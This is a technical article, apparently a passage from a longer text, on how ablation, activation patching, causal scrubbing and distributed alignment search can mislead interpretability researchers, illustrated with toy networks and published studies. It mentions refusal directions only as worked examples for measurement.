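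The AI safety organisation Redwood Research made the main case for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The paper takes the claim that a component "doesn't matter" to mean that the component carries no information the behaviour depends on. This doesn't require the network to ignore the component's values entirely, since replacing them with enormous ones would break almost any model. Resampling tests the claim directly by substituting a value from another prompt, which stays within the component's usual range but has no connection to the current prompt. Zeros and averages, by contrast, may be values that no real prompt produces.

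The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example, which it calls somewhat unrealistic, of how zero ablation can hide a component that the model uses. Suppose developers train a network with dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training. The network learns to rely on modules 1 and 2, and to fall back on module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of module 2 triggers the fallback, so performance barely changes and module 2 looks useless. Resampling instead gives module 2 a normal-looking but wrong value, so the fallback stays off and performance drops.

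Mean ablation can make an irrelevant module look useful or harmful. For example, setting the module to its average might happen to raise a model's numerical predictions. This would increase the error on data where the model already predicts too high, making the module look useful, and reduce the error where the model predicts too low, making it look harmful.

### Activation patching and the recovery score

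Resample ablation takes its replacement from a random prompt, whereas activation patching takes it from a prompt that the experimenter chose for comparison. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in".
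3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the saved one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $LD$. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and here $LD$ is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers then rescale it:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

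Suppose $LD$ is 4 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is $(2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.8$, so patching one component restored 80% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change $LD$, and 1 means it restored $LD$ to its clean value.

A patch can also score high by damaging the model. If the damage leaves the model with no preference between the two cities, $LD$ becomes 0 and recovery is $6/10 = 0.6$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about this and recommends checking the two logits separately. A useful patch should raise the "Paris" logit as well as lower the "Rome" logit.

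They still prefer the logit difference over other metrics when searching for important components. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even cruder, because a component that contributes a lot may not change any answer on its own. But accuracy can be a good choice for confirming a finished hypothesis, since the claim may be about whether the model answers correctly.

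Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Pairing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while pairing an English prompt with its Italian translation shows where it handles the language. "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a shed?" are a good pair for studying refusal because they differ in little besides harmfulness.

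How the prompt is corrupted also affects the results. Some early studies added random noise to the subject's token vectors instead of swapping in another subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they patched blocks of MLP layers, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was only a half to a fifth as high with swapped subjects. They suspect noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and recommend swapping.

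Patching can also miss components that matter. When the researchers scored patches by logit difference in the indirect-object task, they detected at most one of the three known "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, with either method of corrupting the prompt.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse copy, from a corrupted run into a clean one, tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

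Suppose a model has two detectors, $A$ and $B$, that both output 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The model refuses when the model's output is 1. If either detector is enough to cause a refusal, the model's output is $\max(A, B)$. If the model needs both, its output is $\min(A, B)$.

| Edit | Either is enough: $\max(A,B)$ | Both are needed: $\min(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, set $A$ to 1 | 1: refuses | 0: complies |
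| Harmful request, set $A$ to 0 | 1: still refuses | 0: complies |
| Harmful request, set $A$ and $B$ to 0 | 0: complies | 0: complies |

In the first network, $A$ is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. A researcher who ablated only $A$ would see no change and might conclude that the model doesn't use it. Ablating only $B$ would give the same result, so the researcher could dismiss both detectors even though they are the only ones the model has. In the second network, $A$ is necessary but not sufficient, and a researcher who tested only whether $A$ restores refusal would miss its role.

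Terminology varies between sources. *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a reference page from Mechanistic Validity, calls the recovery score "necessity-oriented". But the first network shows that a feature can have a perfect recovery score without being necessary, since patching $A$ into a harmless run gives full recovery, while removing $A$ from a harmful run has no effect.

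Sufficiency is also easier to show late in the network than early. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace" to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron alone restores the behaviour, because its saved activation already reflects the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron therefore counts as sufficient even though it performs only part of the computation.

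Steering is another test of sufficiency. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations, usually multiplied by a chosen strength, and observes what the model writes. The choice of strength affects what the test shows. In the toy example of refusal, adding $r$ once raises the average harmless score from 1.4 to 6.4, the harmful average. Adding it three times raises the score to 16.4, far above the harmful average. If the model refuses only at triple strength, the experiment shows that it can be pushed into refusing, but this is weak evidence about how it decides to refuse.

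### Specificity

An edit is specific if it changes the target behaviour and leaves others alone. Suppose ablating a direction cuts the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 10%. If the model's score on arithmetic also falls from 80% to 40%, the edit has probably broken something more general than refusal. The experimenter should run the edited model on unrelated tasks and report the intended and unintended changes separately. An edit that does nothing leaves unrelated behaviour intact, so averaging the two results can give it a misleadingly high score, as happened with useless autoencoders on RAVEL.

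The other half of the test is a comparable edit elsewhere, such as ablating random directions as well as the refusal direction. Redwood Research describes another example, from a study of a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The researchers had claimed that the network used a few key frequencies. Zeroing those frequencies greatly increased its errors, while zeroing other frequencies chosen at random had no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states.

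### Causal scrubbing

The tests above change one or a few components. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D computes whether either check succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the experimenter can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation can be replaced with one from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making random replacements of both kinds throughout the network. If the hypothesis is correct and complete, the network should perform as well as before.

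The score is again a recovery percentage. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance when scored against shuffled answers. An explanation of what its three main attention heads compute, with details of how two of them do it, recovered 88%. Adding details for the third head lowered this to 72%, so the fuller explanation contained errors or omissions that the less detailed one did not reveal.

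Redwood Research also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding where the current token last appeared and copying the token that followed. In a two-layer model, the simple version recovered only 35%. Letting information flow along several more paths raised this to 86%.

A good score doesn't prove an explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one the network detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour. In comments on the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another comment reported that explanations of modular arithmetic scored quite well under scrubbing. The team gave up interpretability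 research within months, partly because of the negative results.

### Self-repair

When an experimenter ablates a component, later components often change their outputs in ways that partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it makes the ablated component look less important than it was.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when a layer is ablated, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it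 to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. Around the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before, and some MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for individual attention heads, on ordinary training text and in several model families. In the paper's example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because self-repair makes up the other 0.3.

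Rushing and Nanda identified two causes, one of which is normalisation. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger, even if no other component changes its output. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

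The other cause is "anti-erasure". Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the early component contributed 1.

Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss, so Rushing and Nanda doubted that it had a single explanation. They were less worried about searches for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain visible even after partial repair. A search could still wrongly include or exclude borderline components.

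### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the ablated signal in the normal model, and that they counteract it less when the signal weakens.

They tested this in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They scored answers by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

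Each model had a "core" of one or two influential neurons. Swapping the core's activations with those from the partner statement cut the combined margin by 53% to 57%.

The central idea is to put every possible edit of the core on one scale. Let $a$ be the core's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Overwriting the core with a value $v$ gives it a dose of

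$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the core is unchanged. At 0, it favours neither verdict, and at −1, it has the partner's value.

The same scale applies to the toy refusal direction. If a harmful prompt scores 6.4 and its harmless partner scores 1.4, the midpoint is 3.9 and the dose is $2(3.9 - v)/(-5)$.

| Edit to the harmful prompt | New score | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 1 |
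| Mean ablation, average taken over 90% harmful prompts | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Mean ablation, average taken over 50% harmful prompts | 3.9 | 0 |
| Patch from the harmless partner | 1.4 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.56 |
| Steering by subtracting $r$ twice | −3.6 | −3 |

Resample ablation could give 1 or −1 here, depending on whether the random donor is harmful or harmless. With a balanced pool, about half the draws would leave the feature roughly unchanged. Real pairs vary more than this example. Because the formula divides by the difference between the partners, a pair with a small difference can receive a very large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation was neutral on average, but its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some pairs.

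They then set the core to eight chosen doses, from 1 down to −7, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. To do so, they swapped that direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, in a model whose core had received the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive contribution $E$ supports the correct verdict, and a negative one works against it. Between doses of 1 and −1, they propose, the contributions follow a straight line:

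$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A direction with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and a direction with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One neuron in Qwen has an "own" of about −1.79 and a $\gamma$ of −1.16. Its contribution under the formula is −2.95 in the normal model, −1.79 with the core neutral, and −0.63 with the core fully swapped. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but someone who compared only the first and last would see its contribution rise by 2.3 and might call it a backup compensating for the swapped core.

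They report that 68 of the 81 directions follow the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The 68 may include directions that a straight line describes poorly, because a direction qualified if its slope was reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes that could easily be zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

In a separate check of the response's shape, the researchers fitted the lines using only doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variance when each direction had separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, the prediction for Mistral was worse than guessing each direction's average. The new doses lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and a quadratic curve predicted them better than the lines did.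 The results support a gradual response over a sudden switch, but they don't establish that it is linear. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer fit.

In a repeat of the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, where the idea of backup heads originated, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had labelled backups. This is the best evidence that the result extends beyond the original task.

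It doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. The main experiments used one true/false task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth or falsity. Other kinds of components may behave differently. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't rule out a true backup, which would be inactive in the normal model and switch on only after an ablation. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they audited. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

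### When an ablation changes nothing

The dose scale is useful even if the straight-line law is wrong, because it only describes where an edit puts a feature relative to its normal values. A single ablation tests one point on that scale, and most experimenters don't deliberately choose that point or report it.

A null result from one ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. Suppose a researcher mean-ablates a refusal direction, using the average over a dataset that is 90% harmful, and refusals don't fall. In the toy example, this edit lowered the score only from 6.4 to 5.9, so the model could rely entirely on the direction and still refuse. Even a full swap, which lowers the score to 1.4, might not reduce refusals if a second path is enough to produce them, or if components that oppose the signal become less active as it weakens.

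A null result is stronger evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature if refusals stay level at doses of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, with narrow confidence intervals, and if patching the feature into harmless prompts also fails to produce refusals. The researcher should then ablate the direction together with any others suspected of having the same effect, and test the measurement on an edit known to reduce refusals to confirm that it can detect a drop. A positive result also needs checking, because an edit can change behaviour through a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

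## When a successful intervention misleads

A patch can change the output exactly as predicted even if the model never uses the patched feature. For a model to rely on a feature, the feature has to vary with the input, and later layers have to respond to that variation. A patch along one direction can succeed even if later layers don't respond to that variation, because one part of the direction may vary with the input while a different part affects the output.

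### A patch that works through an unused unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network copies its input $x$ to its output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also carries $x$, but no later part of the network uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

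Suppose the network runs on $x = 1$, which gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the activation from $x = 3$, which is (3, 0, 3), along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The two activations score $1/\sqrt 2$ and $3/\sqrt 2$ along $v$. The patch adds the difference, $\sqrt 2$, times $v$:

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + \sqrt 2 \times \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt 2} = (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.$$

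The output of 3 matches what the network would produce for $x = 3$ and what patching $h_3$ would produce. But $h_3$ still has its old value of 1. The patch read the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and wrote half of it into $h_2$, whose output weight of 2 canceled the halving. Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1.

### Distributed alignment search

Few researchers would choose such a direction by hand, but a search that rewards successful patches can find one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the best-known search of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a simple causal diagram of how the model might solve a task, and it learns which subspace of the activations to patch. For a single unit direction $d$, the patch is

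$$h' = h_b + (d \cdot h_s - d \cdot h_b)\,d,$$

where $h_b$ comes from the base run, which receives the patch, and $h_s$ from the source run. The diagram predicts the output after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts $d$ to make that output more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the output matches the diagram's prediction.

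The search is useful because a concept may not align with any single neuron. In Geiger and colleagues' example, a network computes "p and q", with each input coded as 0 or 1. It rotates the pair by 20° and outputs "true" if the sum of the two resulting numbers exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). Copying only the first number from the second input into the first gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false", although changing p to 1 should have made the output "true". Patching along (0.94, 0.34), the direction that encodes p, gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is then 1.88, so the network correctly outputs "true".

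In a harder task, a trained network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 100%, but patching whole neurons reached at most 73%. DAS considers only rotations, whereas a search with unlimited flexibility could match almost any diagram to almost any network.

Even a search limited to rotations can have too much freedom. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed the task at chance level, it achieved nothing in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They regard this experiment as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result also makes a high IIA weaker evidence in a very wide layer than in a narrow one.

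### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 Small performing the indirect-object task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name mover heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

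The researchers trained one direction in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A loss of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a loss above 100% means it prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
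|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The second and third rows test for the illusion. The MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons feed into only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space cannot affect anything later. If a direction works because of what the model reads from it, removing the part in those dimensions should barely reduce its effect. In the residual stream, every dimension can be read by at least one later head, so the researchers removed the part that the name movers cannot read. A further test compares how strongly the inputs differ along each part of the direction. In the MLP, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part, as in the toy network.

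The residual-stream direction passed. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention, and the heads known to produce the signal write to it. So DAS can find a good direction as well as a misleading one.

Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Their best evidence is an even more effective direction they found after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A patch that works equally well on random weights can't show what the layer learned. They found the same pattern when they patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, and showed that editing a fact in an MLP's weights is nearly equivalent to such a patch. This would explain an earlier finding that edits can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

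### Can the effect still be meaningful?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object first that removing the disconnected part of a good direction can make it look bad. In the toy network, the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the connected part of $h_3$'s direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$ raises the output only from 1 to 1.4, which is 20% of the intended change.

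This figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 3, the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make $h_3$ look worse, but here it makes it look better. They are still right that the test fails in the toy network, because the misleading direction also passes after rescaling. With only one output, all directions that affect it share the same connected part, so the test can't distinguish them. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this problem, so the toy example is weak evidence against the GPT-2 result.

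Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They consider 4.2% a failure to find anything. If an intervention lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the model's preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that such partial shifts matter because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three of these shifts together would change the answer. The two teams got similar results, since Wu and colleagues measured about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

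They also criticise the factual-recall experiment for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. DAS could then learn to return the source prompt's answer, whatever the fact. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat confirmed examples as evidence of latent causal structure. For instance, the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal but cancel out, and a patch along one would reveal this structure. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, since it would require almost exact cancellation in layer after layer. They also concede that in the toy network, rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one.

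Judging a claim of reliance doesn't require knowing whether the signal is absent or cancels out. Patching the whole MLP shifted the preference by only 8%, and in the wrong direction, so the model's answers on these sentences don't depend on that layer passing the signal on. A researcher can still claim that a patch there can shift the answer.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Even the good direction behaves strangely, since patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, while patching the whole activation that contains it removed only 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) try to explain how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it.

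Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a site. It involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed there. They express effects as multiples of $T$, the change in the output's log odds when the whole input is replaced. At the readout, which is the last layer's output at the last token, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly $T$ because the model's output depends only on that state.

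Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each dimension. To first order, meaning that we treat the rest of the network as linear, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

If we add up these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. The toy network is linear, so the result is exact there. Going from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$, $\Delta = (2, 0, 2)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$:

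| Direction | $w \cdot d$ | $d \cdot \Delta$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | $\sqrt 2$ | $\sqrt 2$ | 2 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | $-\sqrt 2$ | $\sqrt 2$ | −2 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole state | | | 2 |

A part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example is a small Qwen model that completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". At the readout, intervening on the direction learned by DAS moved the answer by 3.0 $T$, while intervening on the whole state moved it by 1.0 $T$, so the rest of the state must contribute about −2.0 $T$.

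The largest effect that any one direction can have on a pair of inputs is

$$\tfrac12\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big).$$

In the toy network, the largest effect a single direction can have is about 4.16, which would raise the output from 1 to 5.16, although the output for the source input is 3. That direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, the maximum is $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the readout, where a direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. They proved these first-order results and checked them in the proof assistant Lean.

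### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. This loss therefore favours directions with large effects, even when the whole state has a smaller effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout on 90 tasks, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They changed only the objective and started from the same random directions.

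| Objective | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 $T$, depending on the model |
| Squared distance from each pair's total effect | Within 3.0% of $T$ |
| Match to the source run's next-token probabilities | 0.91 to 1.06 $T$, depending on the model |

With cross-entropy, the effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 model-task combinations kept for analysis. The excess generally remained on new prompts, so it isn't ordinary overfitting.

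A direction trained to have effect $T$ unsurprisingly ends up with an effect near $T$. The experiment matters because it shows that the size of a learned effect depends largely on the target the researcher chose. It doesn't show that the squared-error directions are the model's own features.

Earlier in the network, the effect of copying the whole state varies from site to site. In six smaller models, the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the Qwen model, copying the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 $T$, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86 $T$. Most of the difference arose because the last token attended more to the patched word than it does when the whole state is copied. Holding all later attention patterns at their unpatched values reduced the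 learned direction's effect to 0.09 $T$. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the learned directions' total excess over the whole-state effect, but only 10% of the whole-state effect itself.

DAS also changed the answer at 4,300 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$. Using $T$ as the target for the squared error didn't help much here, because most sites carry only a fraction of $T$. Using each site's own whole-state effect as the target brought the learned effects close to that value.

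### The CausalGym ranking

These results change how to read benchmarks that rank methods by the size of their effects. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven methods of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks. In one task, changing "author" to "authors" early in the sentence should change the predicted verb from "is" to "are". In the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42 and a difference of averages 2.91.

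Arora and colleagues knew that DAS can force a model into arbitrary answers, so they also subtracted each method's score on control tasks with meaningless labels. This changed the order of the methods, with the probe scoring 3.79, the difference of averages 2.85 and DAS 2.48.

Tanyel and Ayvaz re-analyzed the published scores by dividing them by those of whole-state patching, the benchmark's baseline. DAS typically scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as the baseline and beat it in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. Probes, differences of averages and two unsupervised methods together beat it in 92 of 1,044. The benchmark's code had also swapped the base and source positions, which affected 19 tasks. Correcting this raised the scores of probes and differences of averages nearly to the baseline, but DAS still scored above it.

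DAS's lead might have come from finding better places to intervene. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and measured whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. The excess there was 1.02 to 1.08 times DAS's lead, so it accounts for the entire lead. Some of the benchmark's other conclusions held up, including its path through Pythia-1B for words such as "ever" that need a negative word before them.

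### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect $e$ compare it with whole-state patching:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, either alone or as an addition to a patch of one other region in that layer, whichever is larger. Call this $G^*$ and report its confidence interval.
2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count the excess by itself as stronger evidence about the site.
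3. If $e$ is reliably above zero but $G^*$ is not, don't take $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. The first three rows below come from the movie review, and the last comes from a sentence about a doctor. All effects are given as multiples of $T$.

| Site | $e$ | $G^*$ | $e$ with attention fixed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
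| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Large excess, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Large excess, none through attention |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 | No evidence that the network uses the site |

The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and works for directions found by any method. But it measures only the size of an effect. The misleading direction in the toy network would pass, because it has the same effect as the whole state. GPT-2's residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state, even though other evidence supports that direction. A low ratio isn't evidence against a direction either, because a site may have its effect only in combination with another site.

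Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is less prone to this problem than a DAS direction because it is a difference of averages. To first order, patching along such a difference has the same effect as patching the whole state if every pair of prompts changes the activation along one line and each prompt's class determines its label. However, Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions partly by their effect, and they ablated and added the direction instead of swapping it between runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their own numbers don't apply to ablation or addition.

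### Activations outside their natural range

Natural activations in the toy network always have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so no input could produce the patched activation (2, 1, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often patches create such activations and when this matters.

Unnatural activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce one outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found unnatural activations with three common methods: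 adding a difference of averages, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

An unnatural activation is harmless if it affects later computation the same way a natural one would. This happens when the change lies entirely in dimensions disconnected from later computation, or when the patch changes a number from 0.5 to 3 but later layers depend only on whether it is positive. Whether the activation is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that never reaches the output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

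The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that type. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$ and three units that output zero whenever their input is negative:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d).$$

The network outputs "A" if the units sum to more than zero. Natural A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which switches on $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switches on $u_2$. Natural B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on no units. The A average minus the B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A", as a researcher would predict. But $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both zero, and the whole score comes from $u_3$, which no natural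 input switches on.

Grant and colleagues propose a safeguard that moves the patched activation to the nearest blend of natural A activations. The answer "A" then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused that answer. But the nearest blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as A. The disappearance is therefore only weak evidence about the patch. Their other suggestion, checking which units switch on only after the patch, identifies the problem directly.

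A hidden pathway can also cause problems that the original test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, with a third answer "C" and an extra number that represents context, the same patch produces "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the patch, the network produces "C" only when the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would see the patch succeed every time. Similarly, a refusal patch that works on single English questions might have other effects in a long conversation.

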